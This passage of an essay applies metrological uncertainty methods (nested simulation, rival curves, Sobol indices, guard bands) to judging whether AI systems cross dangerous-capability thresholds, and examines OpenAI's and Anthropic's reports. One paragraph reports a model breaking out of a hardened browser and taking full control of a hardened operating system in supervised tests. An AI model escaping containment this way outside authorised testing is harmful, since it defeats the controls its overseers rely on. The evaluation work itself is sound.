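After many passes, 9% of the entries in the third column are 100 and the other 91% are 0, while the fourth column contains a range of moderate shares. The analyst summarises each column separately. An ordinary simulation that draws a new S and a new T for every trial gives 9.0% in both cases, so its output can't be used to tell them apart.

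The inner loop needs enough actors per pass. With only ten, random variation in which actors are drawn raises the standard deviation of the shares in the fourth column from 0.079 to 0.117, while with 1,000 the effect is negligible. But if the threat comes from ten groups, that variation is part of the real uncertainty, and ten is the right number.

A person has to decide which loop an input belongs in. An expert who says that the threshold is "somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8" may be unsure about one number or may be describing a varied population, so the interviewer has to ask which one the expert means.

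### Nested simulation in machine-learning measurements

Angrisani and colleagues used nested loops for a different purpose. They studied measurements in which a trained machine-learning model converts sensor readings into the quantity of interest. The model only approximates the true relationship, so passing the readings' distributions through it leaves out the model's own error.

The method first calibrates the model on cases with known answers to get a distribution for its error at each output level. The outer loop then draws M sets of sensor readings and runs the model on each. For each output, the inner loop draws Q values from the matching error distribution. The method pools the M × Q results into a single distribution and summarises it as in Supplement 1, using the shortest 95% interval.

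Two case studies apply this to public data. In one, a small neural network estimates the electrical output of a gas-and-steam power plant from temperature, pressure, humidity and vacuum. In the other, a network designed for time series estimates a lithium-ion battery's charge level from its voltage, current and temperature.

| | Power plant (MW) | Battery charge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 451.0 | 85.8 |
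| Standard uncertainty from the sensors | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Standard uncertainty from the model | about 0.6 | about 0.3 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 95% interval, sensors only | 448.3 to 453.4 | 83.5 to 88.1 |
| 95% interval, nested simulation | 448.0 to 454.1 | 83.5 to 88.4 |
| 95% interval, combined uncertainty and a normal distribution | 447.8 to 454.4 | 83.0 to 88.6 |

Allowing for the model's error widens the interval by 20% for the power plant and by 7% for the battery. Adding the two variances gives the same combined uncertainty without a nested simulation. But the simulation also gives the shape of the distribution, and so a somewhat shorter interval than one that assumes a normal distribution.

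Pooling all the results is correct here because the power plant has only one output at a given moment, so both loops represent ignorance about that one value. It would be wrong for a population of actors whose differences matter.

Calibration is the larger obstacle to borrowing this method. For the power plant, the researchers had 30 calibration cases for each output value, but there is no collection of AI systems with known uplift. Even with good data, the result depends heavily on how the analyst assesses the error. The plant network's root-mean-square error was 4.7 MW, about eight times the 0.6 MW used in the calculation. Noise that the researchers had added to the input data presumably explains part of this gap.

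### Rival curve shapes

Giving T a distribution still assumes that the curve is a step. The analyst may doubt that too, especially if the curve is based on expert judgement. Three rival curves give different mean outputs for the system that scores 0.45: 0.0083 for the logistic curve with w = 0.02, 0.32 for the logistic curve with w = 0.20, and 0.45 for the straight line f(S) = S.

The analyst could average over the models, weighting each curve by its plausibility. In a simulation, each trial uses a curve drawn according to the weights and a randomly drawn score. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the mean output is 0.15 and the standard uncertainty is 0.18. Disagreement between the curves accounts for 94% of the variance. The narrow logistic curve has the largest weight but contributes only 3% of the mean, so the mean depends mostly on the curves the analyst thinks less likely. Moving ten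 points of weight from the narrow curve to the straight line raises the mean to 0.19.

An average is useful when someone needs a single figure for expected harm. The weights can also be updated on evidence with Bayes' theorem. Suppose that five of the 77 novices in the earlier invented trial succeed. The narrow curve predicts about 5 successes, the wide one 16 and the straight line 20. This result reduces the combined weight of the wide curve and the straight line from 40% to about 0.1%, and the mean output drops to 0.009.

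But evidence can only distinguish between curves that give different predictions at the scores tested. If the candidates were two narrow curves with thresholds at 0.50 and 0.60 and equal starting weights, the same trial would move the weights only to 36% and 64%. Beyond the tested scores, the weights still rest on judgment.

Averaging experts' estimates can also produce an answer that none of them holds. In the malware workshop run by Murray and colleagues, a group of three experts estimated an uplift of 47 percentage points for the hardest exercise, and a group of two estimated 13. The average over the five experts is 33, which neither group had argued for, and it is closer to 47 only because that group had more members.

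Reporting each curve separately avoids this problem and requires no weights. A reader who sees 0.0083, 0.32 and 0.45, each with the argument for its curve, knows what the disagreement is about and can judge the arguments. But anyone who has to act on the report must still weigh the curves, perhaps with less knowledge than the analyst and without writing the weights down. They can also easily pick whichever curve supports a decision they have already made. Six uncertain choices with two options each would produce 64 separate results.

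A third approach is to calculate bounds. A probability box is a pair of distribution functions, one lower and one upper, that bound the output's unknown distribution function. Suppose the experts place T between 0.50 and 0.70 but will not say whether any value in that range is more probable than another. The analyst then runs the logistic curve with w = 0.02 at both limits.

| Limit on the output | Lowest probability of exceeding it (T = 0.70) | Highest probability of exceeding it (T = 0.50) |
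|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | 16% |
| 0.9 | practically 0 | 3.0% |

The mean output lies between 0.00008 and 0.21. A rectangular distribution for T over the same range would give a 2.1% chance of exceeding 0.5, rather than a range from practically 0 to 16%. The extra precision comes from an assumption that the experts declined to make.

Bounds work well when every value of T in the range leads to the same conclusion. For a system that scores 0.20 with the same standard uncertainty, the highest probability of exceeding 0.5 is about one in a billion. At a score of 0.45, the bounds are too wide to settle much. Bounds also depend entirely on the ends of the range, which experts usually find hardest to judge. At 0.45, lowering the bottom of the range from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the highest probability of exceeding 0.5 from 16% to 50%.

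When a curve rests on a few experts' judgement, it seems best to start by reporting a separate result for each plausible curve, because there are usually only a few distinct arguments. Bounds can then show whether the choice of curve matters for the decision. If it does and the analyst must give a single figure, they can average the results and print the weights next to it. None of these methods accounts for a curve that nobody thought of.

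### Do 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time?

Metrologists disagree about whether 95% intervals from Supplement 1 should have a 95% long-run success rate, meaning that if an evaluator reported them for a hundred systems, about 95 would contain the true uplift. *On the meaning of coverage probabilities* (2009) attributes to Willink, Hall, and Possolo and colleagues the view that they should have this success rate. The paper itself argues instead that the 95% can only be a degree of belief that a particular interval contains the value. It attributes that position to Lira, who had used an example to examine the success-rate criterion in *On the long-run success rate of coverage intervals* (2008).

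Willink and White, in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, base their argument on the purpose of uncertainty statements. A biscuit manufacturer who promises 200 g per packet sets the filling limit a little higher to allow for weighing errors. If the stated uncertainty is too small, customers get underweight packets, and if it is too large, the manufacturer gives biscuits away. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how often the errors will really occur, as does someone who sets a safety limit on a benchmark score.

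When a model has one input, the score S, and its curve f always rises, the output interval contains the true output exactly as often as the score interval contains the true score, however steep the curve is. If the symmetric 95% interval for S runs from a to b, the symmetric Monte Carlo interval for the output runs from f(a) to f(b), because f keeps the outputs in the same order as the scores. The true output is between f(a) and f(b) exactly when the true score is between a and b, so if the score interval contains the true score in 95% of repetitions, the output interval contains the true output in the same 95%. With a hard step, the output interval contains the true output at least as often.

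This result assumes the curve is right. If the analyst puts the threshold at 0.60 when it is really at 0.50, the 95% interval for the system with a true score of 0.45 contains the true uplift in only 48% of repetitions. If the threshold is really at 0.45, the figure is 15%.

### Where the success rate breaks down

The guarantee no longer holds when the model has several inputs, even if the output rises with each one. Suppose uplift depends on a system's best score among several skills, and the true scores are equal. The evaluator measures each skill with the same standard uncertainty and independent normal errors, then follows Supplement 1.

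| Number of skills | How often the symmetric 95% interval contains the true best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

The highest of ten measured scores is probably above its true value. The simulation then adds new errors to all ten and takes the highest again, so the interval is too high. If uplift depends on the weakest skill instead, as in a chain where every step must succeed, the success rates are the same but the intervals are too low. Intervals that are too low are more dangerous in a safety assessment.

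Willink and White attribute failures of this kind to where the simulation is centred. Supplement 1 draws values around the measured values, but the errors occurred around the true ones. This makes no difference for a linear model, but a nonlinear model may behave differently near the measured values than near the true ones.

A curve with a turning point also causes trouble. Willink and White describe an example from Hall in which a laboratory measures two components of a quantity, X₁ and X₂, to find its magnitude, √(X₁² + X₂²). When the true values of both components are close to zero, the 95% interval misses the true magnitude every time. Suppose each component has standard uncertainty u. The lowest possible interval occurs when both readings are zero. The simulated magnitude then has a probability of 1 − exp(−a²/2u²) of being below a, which reaches 2.5% at a = 0.225u. The symmetric interval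 therefore never starts below 0.225u, so it can't contain a smaller true magnitude.

They give a second example farther from zero, the sum X₁² + X₂² with both true values at 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and say the success rate is below 90%. A direct calculation gives about 95%. The rate falls below 90% only when the true magnitude is less than about one standard deviation, so the problem is severe but limited to a small region. An uplift curve could change direction in a similar way if weak systems misled users and lowered their chance of success, while better systems raised it.

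Intervals can also contain the true value too often. When many inputs each come from four readings, the t-distributions that Supplement 1 assigns make the final interval about 1.7 times as wide as the classical one. The classical interval already contains the true value 95% of the time, and the wider one would contain it more than 99.9% of the time.

### The Bayesian reply

Mana and Palmisano (2014), in *Interval estimations in metrology*, reply that a success rate depends on which cases one counts. The critics fix the true value and consider many possible readings, and a confidence interval achieves its stated rate over those cases. A Bayesian interval applies to one known reading, so the matching test is to fix the reading and consider the many true values that could have produced it. Bayesian intervals achieve their stated rate over these cases when the true values are distributed as the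 prior assumes.

They also show that a procedure with a good success rate can produce intervals that are obviously wrong. Suppose a quantity must be positive and an instrument's reading x has a normal error with standard uncertainty u. The interval from x − u to x + u contains the true value in 68% of repetitions. But if the reading is below −u, the whole interval is negative and must be wrong. The 68% rate counts these useless intervals as failures. If the laboratory discards them and measures again, the rate rises above 68% by an amount that depends on the unknown true value.

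The same reply applies to the ten skills. Supplement 1, used without further information, treats the ten true scores as unrelated, which makes ten equal scores very unusual. Averaged over cases in which the scores are unrelated and widely spread, the intervals would contain the true value about 95% of the time. The arithmetic on both sides is correct, but a system that is good at one skill is often good at related ones, so treating the scores as unrelated poorly describes what evaluators know. A hierarchical model, like the one for groups of related tasks, would pull the extreme readings towards the average and remove much of the error.

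Choosing a prior is difficult because whether a prior is flat depends on the scale, as with the rectangular distribution for P₀. In Willink and White's example, the resistance of an electronic thermometer changes nonlinearly with temperature. A flat prior for the resistance gives a different result from a flat prior for the temperature, and Willink and White see nothing to suggest which is correct. *Non-informative priors in GUM Supplement 1* (2011) also reports an inconsistency in the Supplement's choice of priors.

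A threshold curve makes this difference much larger. With a flat prior for the score, the most probable score for the example's system is 0.45. A flat prior for the uplift on the logistic curve puts most of the prior probability on scores near the threshold, because that is where the uplift changes. The most probable score then becomes 0.55, where the uplift is more than 100 times as large. The flat prior for uplift is hard to defend because it assumes that most systems are close to the threshold, but someone might choose it thinking it is neutral.

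Willink and White want metrologists to insist on methods with proven long-term performance. An analyst can test a method's performance without settling the philosophical question. The analyst chooses several plausible sets of true values, simulates readings from each, runs the whole procedure on every set of readings, and counts how often the interval contains the true result. A low success rate for true values that could easily occur is a good reason to change the priors or the type of interval.

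### Virtual experiments

Laboratories also use simulated readings to calculate the uncertainty itself. In a virtual experiment, a program assumes a value for the quantity, simulates the instrument with its possible errors, and analyses each set of simulated data as if it were real. The spread of the results serves as the uncertainty. Supplement 1 instead keeps the real data and draws possible corrections to them. Users of virtual experiments often claim to comply with the Supplement, and Kok and van Dijk (2025), in *Measurement Uncertainty Evaluation*, checked whether the two methods' results agree.

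Kok and van Dijk built five artificial cases to bring out differences between the two procedures. In these cases, the virtual experiment's standard uncertainty ranged from 0.51 to 1.35 times the Supplement's. A major reason for the difference is that the virtual experiment varies the instrument's properties when it creates the data but fixes them at their best estimates when it analyses the data, which can miss part of their effect. In a more realistic sixth case, fitting a circle to four points measured by a coordinate measuring machine, the ratio was 1.00. Kok and van Dijk found no real measurement in which the two procedures disagreed.

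They also compared the success rates of both procedures' 95% intervals in the five artificial cases, repeating each case 10,000 times. Both procedures averaged close to 95%, although the rates sometimes differed greatly for particular parameter values, so they could not name a better procedure on this criterion.

Supplement 1 and a virtual experiment give the same distribution for the logistic curve with an uncertain T, because changing T only shifts the curve sideways. A virtual experiment would start from a system with a fixed uplift, draw T and a measurement error to simulate its score, and convert that score back to uplift with T set to 0.60. The distance between score and threshold has a standard deviation of 0.112 in both procedures. If the width w were also uncertain, the results could differ, because the virtual experiment multiplies by w while Supplement 1 divides by it.

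## Finding what drives the result and reporting it

A developer who wants a firmer uplift estimate could run more test tasks, pay for an uplift trial, or ask more experts about the shape of the curve. The best choice depends on which input contributes most to the uncertainty in the result.

Laboratories usually look for the input that drives the result with an uncertainty budget, a table that multiplies each input's standard uncertainty by its sensitivity coefficient. OIML's edition of Supplement 1 says a budget can help identify the dominant terms, but calls it "a qualitative tool" when whole distributions must be propagated through the model. With a threshold model, a budget can rank the terms in the wrong order.

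### Why an uncertainty budget misleads near a threshold

In this example, the logistic curve again has S estimated at 0.45 and T at 0.60, with standard uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.10. The width w is now also uncertain, and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.005 and 0.035. The table compares the budget with the substitute from an annex of the Supplement. In that method, the analyst holds every input but one at its best estimate, draws values of the remaining input, and takes the standard deviation of the outputs.

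| Input | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution in the budget | Contribution by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold position T | 0.10 | −0.028 | 0.0028 | 0.21 |
| Threshold width w | 0.0087 | 0.21 | 0.0018 | 0.0037 |
| Score S | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.0014 | 0.038 |

The uncertainty budget ranks the width above the score, but in the simulation the score contributes ten times as much as the width. At a score of 0.45, even the largest plausible width raises the output only to 0.014, while a score three standard uncertainties higher raises it to 0.5. The budget also understates the contribution of T by a factor of 77.

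Dividing a simulated contribution by the input's standard uncertainty gives a new sensitivity coefficient, which for S is 0.76 instead of 0.028. OIML's edition explains that this coefficient corresponds to keeping every higher-order term of the Taylor series.

A budget also applies to only one score. For a system that scores 0.60, the coefficient for w is zero, and the coefficients for S and T are 12.5 and −12.5.

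### What varying one input at a time leaves out

The Supplement's substitute still leaves out the effect of two inputs being wrong together. In the hard step, the simplest example, the variance of the output is 0.0013 if only S varies, 0.062 if only T varies, and 0.082 if both vary. The separate variances add up to less than the joint variance, so varying one input at a time misses 22% of it.

With T held at 0.60, users gain nothing unless the score is three standard uncertainties too low. But T has a 16% chance of being below 0.50, and in that case a score one standard uncertainty too low is enough. The effect of one input depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

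Interactions can account for an input's entire effect, as they do for the air density and the weight's density in the mass calibration. The Supplement's substitute gives both densities a contribution of zero.

### Sobol indices

Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, let all the inputs vary at once. For independent inputs, each input has two of them:

first-order index of Xᵢ = Var(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / Var(Y),

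total index of Xᵢ = 1 − Var(E(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)) / Var(Y).

E(Y | Xᵢ) is the mean output when Xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. A nested simulation can calculate it. For the first-order index of T, the outer loop draws a threshold, and the inner loop draws many scores and averages the outputs. With the hard step, this average is 0.001 when T is 0.60, 0.16 when T is 0.50 and 0.84 when T is 0.40. The variance of these averages over all values of T is 0.041, about half the total variance of 0.082.

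| Input | Share of the variance of S − T | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score S | 20% | 8% | 49% |
| Threshold position T | 80% | 51% | 92% |

T contributes 80% of the variance of S − T because 0.10² is four times 0.05². After the step, learning T exactly would remove 51% of the output's variance on average, and learning S exactly would remove only 8%. The rest, over 40%, comes from their interaction. The total index of S is much larger than its first-order index because S would account for all the remaining uncertainty once T was known.

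### Measures aimed at the exceedance probability

Variance is the wrong thing to explain when a heavy-tailed loss makes it infinite, which leaves the Sobol indices undefined, or when a decision depends only on whether the output exceeds a limit. In both cases, the analyst can replace the output with 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't, then calculate the same indices. For the logistic curve and a limit of one half, this gives exactly the figures in the table for the hard step.

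For a simpler check, the analyst can take the trials already run and look at the inputs of those that exceed the limit. In the example, the average threshold in these trials is 0.44, which is 1.6 standard uncertainties below its estimate. The average score is 0.49, only 0.8 standard uncertainties above its estimate. When users gain, it is mainly because the threshold is lower than estimated.

The most direct measure is to reduce one input's uncertainty in the program and recalculate the exceedance probability.

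### More test tasks or better knowledge of the threshold

The table shows this for several starting points, with S estimated at 0.45 and T at 0.60 throughout. Using ten times as many independent tasks divides u(S) by √10, or about 3.2.

| u(S) | u(T) | Probability that S exceeds T | With ten times as many tasks | With u(T) halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 9.0% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.21% | 0.36% |
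| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.27% | practically 0 | 0.16% |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 20% | 8.8% | 17% |

In the first row, the running example, adding 900 tasks lowers the probability much less than halving the uncertainty in T does. Even an infinite number of tasks would lower it only to 6.7%. A developer in this position should spend its evaluation budget on finding out where the threshold is, for example through uplift trials or tests that resemble the real activity. Murray and colleagues say that one reason to build risk models is to identify the largest sources of uncertainty, and so where further evaluation would help most.

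The advice reverses when the threshold is already well known, as in the second and third rows, or when the score is very uncertain. In the last row, u(S) is 0.15, which could happen if the tasks were strongly correlated. In that case, adding tasks is the better use of effort, provided they come from new groups rather than the existing ones.

Cost can also reverse which uncertainty is worth reducing first. Halving u(T) from 0.10 to 0.05 takes new evidence that, on its own, would give the threshold a standard uncertainty of 0.058. The invented trial with 77 novices could hardly distinguish a threshold of 0.50 from one of 0.60, so evidence that good may be expensive or impossible to get, while test tasks are usually cheaper.

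All these figures assume that the best estimates do not change, but new evidence normally changes them. The exceedance probability, averaged over everything a study might find, remains 9.0%. Better evidence moves the probability towards 0 or 1, and nobody knows beforehand which. A study that halves u(T) has a 26% chance of raising the probability above 9.0%.

A more useful question is therefore how likely a study is to change a decision. Suppose the developer may release the system without extra safeguards only if the probability is below 5%. Running the 900 extra tasks has a 36% chance of bringing it below 5%, and studying T has a 65% chance.

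### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the calculation and to see which parts are guesses. The table lists this information for the logistic curve with w = 0.02 and an uncertain T.

| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| The output quantity and whom it concerns | Share of the largest possible uplift, for one invented threat and one kind of user |
| The model and its source | Logistic curve with w = 0.02, an assumption with no trial behind it |
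| The distribution of each input and its basis | S: normal, 0.45 with u = 0.05, from 45 of 100 tasks. T: normal, 0.60 with u = 0.10, a guess about one threshold shared by all actors. S and T independent |
| The number of trials M and the simulation error | 1,000,000 trials, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points in the 9.0% below |
| The median and other quantiles | Median 0.0006, 90th percentile 0.42, 95th percentile 0.84 |
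| The exceedance probability for each stated limit | 17% for a tenth of the possible uplift, 9.0% for half |
| The mean, if it exists | 0.10 |
| Results under rival curves | Mean of 0.33 with w = 0.20, and 0.45 with a straight line |

The quantiles show that the result is heavily skewed, with half of the distribution below 0.0006 and 5% above 0.84. A mean of 0.10 with a standard uncertainty would hide this skew. If the output is a loss whose distribution has no finite mean, the analyst should say so and leave the mean out.

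The exceedance probability isn't enough on its own either. With w = 0.20, the chance of exceeding half of the possible uplift is still 9.0%, but the mean is more than three times as large, because many moderate outputs replace the near-zero ones.

### Decision rules from industrial inspection

A report on uplift usually leads to a decision to release or restrict a system. Metrologists have a guide for this kind of decision, JCGM 106, published in 2012 and available from OIML. It covers inspecting an item, such as a resistor or a water sample, to decide whether one of its properties meets a requirement.

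The guide distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the unobservable true value, from an acceptance limit, which the inspector applies to the measured value. Under simple acceptance, the two limits coincide, and the true value of an item measured right at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. Moving the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit leaves a guard band between them. A common guard band is two standard uncertainties wide, which keeps the chance that an accepted item fails the requirement to at most 2.3% if the distribution is normal.

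For the running example, simple acceptance would pass any system that scores below 0.60. A guard band of 2u(S) would lower the limit to 0.50, and the system that scores 0.45 would still pass. But this guard band treats T as exact, like a tolerance limit specified in a factory. For a real threat, T is itself an estimate, so the guard band should use the uncertainty of S − T, which is 0.112. This lowers the limit to 0.38, and the system fails.

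The guard band should be on the score, not on the uplift. The uplift estimate of 0.00055 is more than 350 standard uncertainties below a limit of 0.5 when the linear rule is used to calculate the uncertainty, so any ordinary guard band would let the system through. JCGM 106 also has a general rule that avoids this problem by calculating the probability of conforming directly from the distribution. It assumes that the analyst has already corrected for known systematic errors, so the analyst has to correct for the estimated effect of weak elicitation first.

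A tighter limit rejects more good items. In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes resistors of which 90 in 100 meet the specification. Inspection with a narrow guard band accepts 84, about one of which is bad, and rejects 16, of which 7 are good. The guide calls the probability of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For a given measuring system, lowering one raises the other. The guide leaves how to balance them as a business or policy decision.

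If someone can say how much worse one error is than the other, the choice between releasing and restricting the system can be calculated. Let p be the probability that the system exceeds the threshold, and suppose that wrongly releasing it is k times as bad as wrongly restricting it. Releasing has the lower expected loss when pk < 1 − p, which means p < 1/(1 + k).

| Cost ratio k | Highest acceptable p | Highest acceptable score if T is exactly 0.60 | Highest acceptable score if u(T) = 0.10 |
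|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.536 | 0.457 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.518 | 0.416 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.484 | 0.340 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.445 | 0.255 |

With an uncertain threshold, the system that scores 0.45 passes when k is 9 and fails when k is 19. If a study halved u(T) and left the estimate at 0.60, the limit for k = 19 would rise to 0.484 and the system would pass. This rule gives a developer a financial incentive to fund better evidence about the threshold.

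JCGM 106 also describes the opposite rule, guarded rejection, for when an authority wants clear evidence before it acts. With a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. In the AI example, the limit would be a score of 0.78 if a regulator had to be 95% sure of danger before restricting a system, and 0.42 if a developer had to be 95% sure of safety before releasing it. Between those scores, the decision depends on whether the regulator must show danger or the developer must show safety.

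### How OpenAI states its findings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

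On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet them. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model meets the Critical threshold.

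In the terms of JCGM 106, acting on "cannot rule out" is guarded acceptance, because OpenAI treated the model as dangerous until it had evidence of safety. The width of the guard band is unknown because OpenAI gave no probability, and "cannot rule out" is true at both 2% and 60%.

The September finding required less inference from scores because Astra had already shown what it could do. In tests supervised by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws. The remaining doubt is about the word "many". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

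The biology findings rely on scores and thresholds, much as the running example does. OpenAI compares four test results with "indicative thresholds", most of them based on how well human experts did. Astra refused many questions, so the card also gives scores that count refusals as successes.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
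| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Using the last column, OpenAI finds three of the four above their thresholds and, as a precaution, treats the model as High. On the tacit-knowledge test, whether the model is above the threshold depends entirely on how one counts refusals.

ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If they are independent, the adjusted score of 45.4% has a standard uncertainty of 4.8 percentage points, and there is a 3.6% chance that the true score is above the 54% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it is the 80th percentile of only 19 scientists' scores. A 95% interval for the true 80th percentile runs from about the 12th-lowest of those scores to the highest. As in the running example, adding questions to the test would not reduce this uncertainty.

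For the Critical level in biology, the thresholds for three of the four tests draw on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says these thresholds were difficult to set and gives each as a single number. The spread of the experts' answers would be a natural starting point for T's distribution.

The card gives 95% confidence intervals for the rate at which Astra resists attempts to bypass its refusals, and it states that capability tests give only a lower bound on capability. But it reports its conclusions about the thresholds as categories, without the probability that each threshold is exceeded.

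### How Anthropic states its findings

Anthropic often states its conclusions as comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing "very low" alignment risk.

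Comparing a newer system with an older one has the advantage that nobody needs to know the threshold T. If the older system is acceptable and the newer one is no more capable, the newer one is also acceptable, wherever the threshold is. However, this conclusion may be wrong if the earlier judgement was, and the comparison is uncertain too. If two systems score 0.45 and 0.44, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 and independent errors, there is a 44% chance that the lower-scoring system is the more capable one.

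Anthropic also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Such a judgement depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised version requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. If a change in wording moved T from 0.60 to 0.70 in the running example, the exceedance probability would fall from 9.0% to 1.3% without any new evidence about the system.

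In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one of its assessments to "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can learn the direction of the change from this, but not its size.

### Would numbers be false precision?

Developers have a reasonable argument for reporting the result in words instead of as a number. The 9.0% in the running example depends on a guess about u(T), and halving or doubling that guess changes the result to 1.7% or 23%. Printing "9.0%" suggests knowledge that nobody has, and readers may remember the number without remembering that it depends on a guess. A company could also choose u(T) to get the answer it wants.

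Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A regulator can enforce such a limit only if someone calculates a failure rate to compare with it. Aircraft makers can calculate one from long records of component failures, but AI developers have no comparable records. The aviation example therefore supports setting numerical limits for AI more than it supports trusting the first estimates.

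A compromise is to report coarse bands. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others that uses bands spanning orders of magnitude. Bands avoid false precision, but they add jumps of their own at the boundaries. A system at 9% and one at 11% could fall in different bands even though the evidence for the two is practically the same.

Describing the result in words instead of numbers still relies on a guess about T. Anyone who releases a system or holds it back acts as if p were below or above some limit, and leaving the number out makes that assumption harder to criticise. It is more honest to round the result and show how it depends on the guess. Here p is about 1 in 11, but it could be anywhere from 1 in 60 to 1 in 4 depending on how well anyone knows the threshold.

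The right decision can be clear even when the range is that wide. By the cost rule above, releasing the example's system is justified across the whole range if a wrong release is less than about 3 times as bad as a wrong restriction, and nowhere in the range if it is more than about 58 times as bad. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than a delayed product should therefore restrict the system, whichever figure in the range is right.
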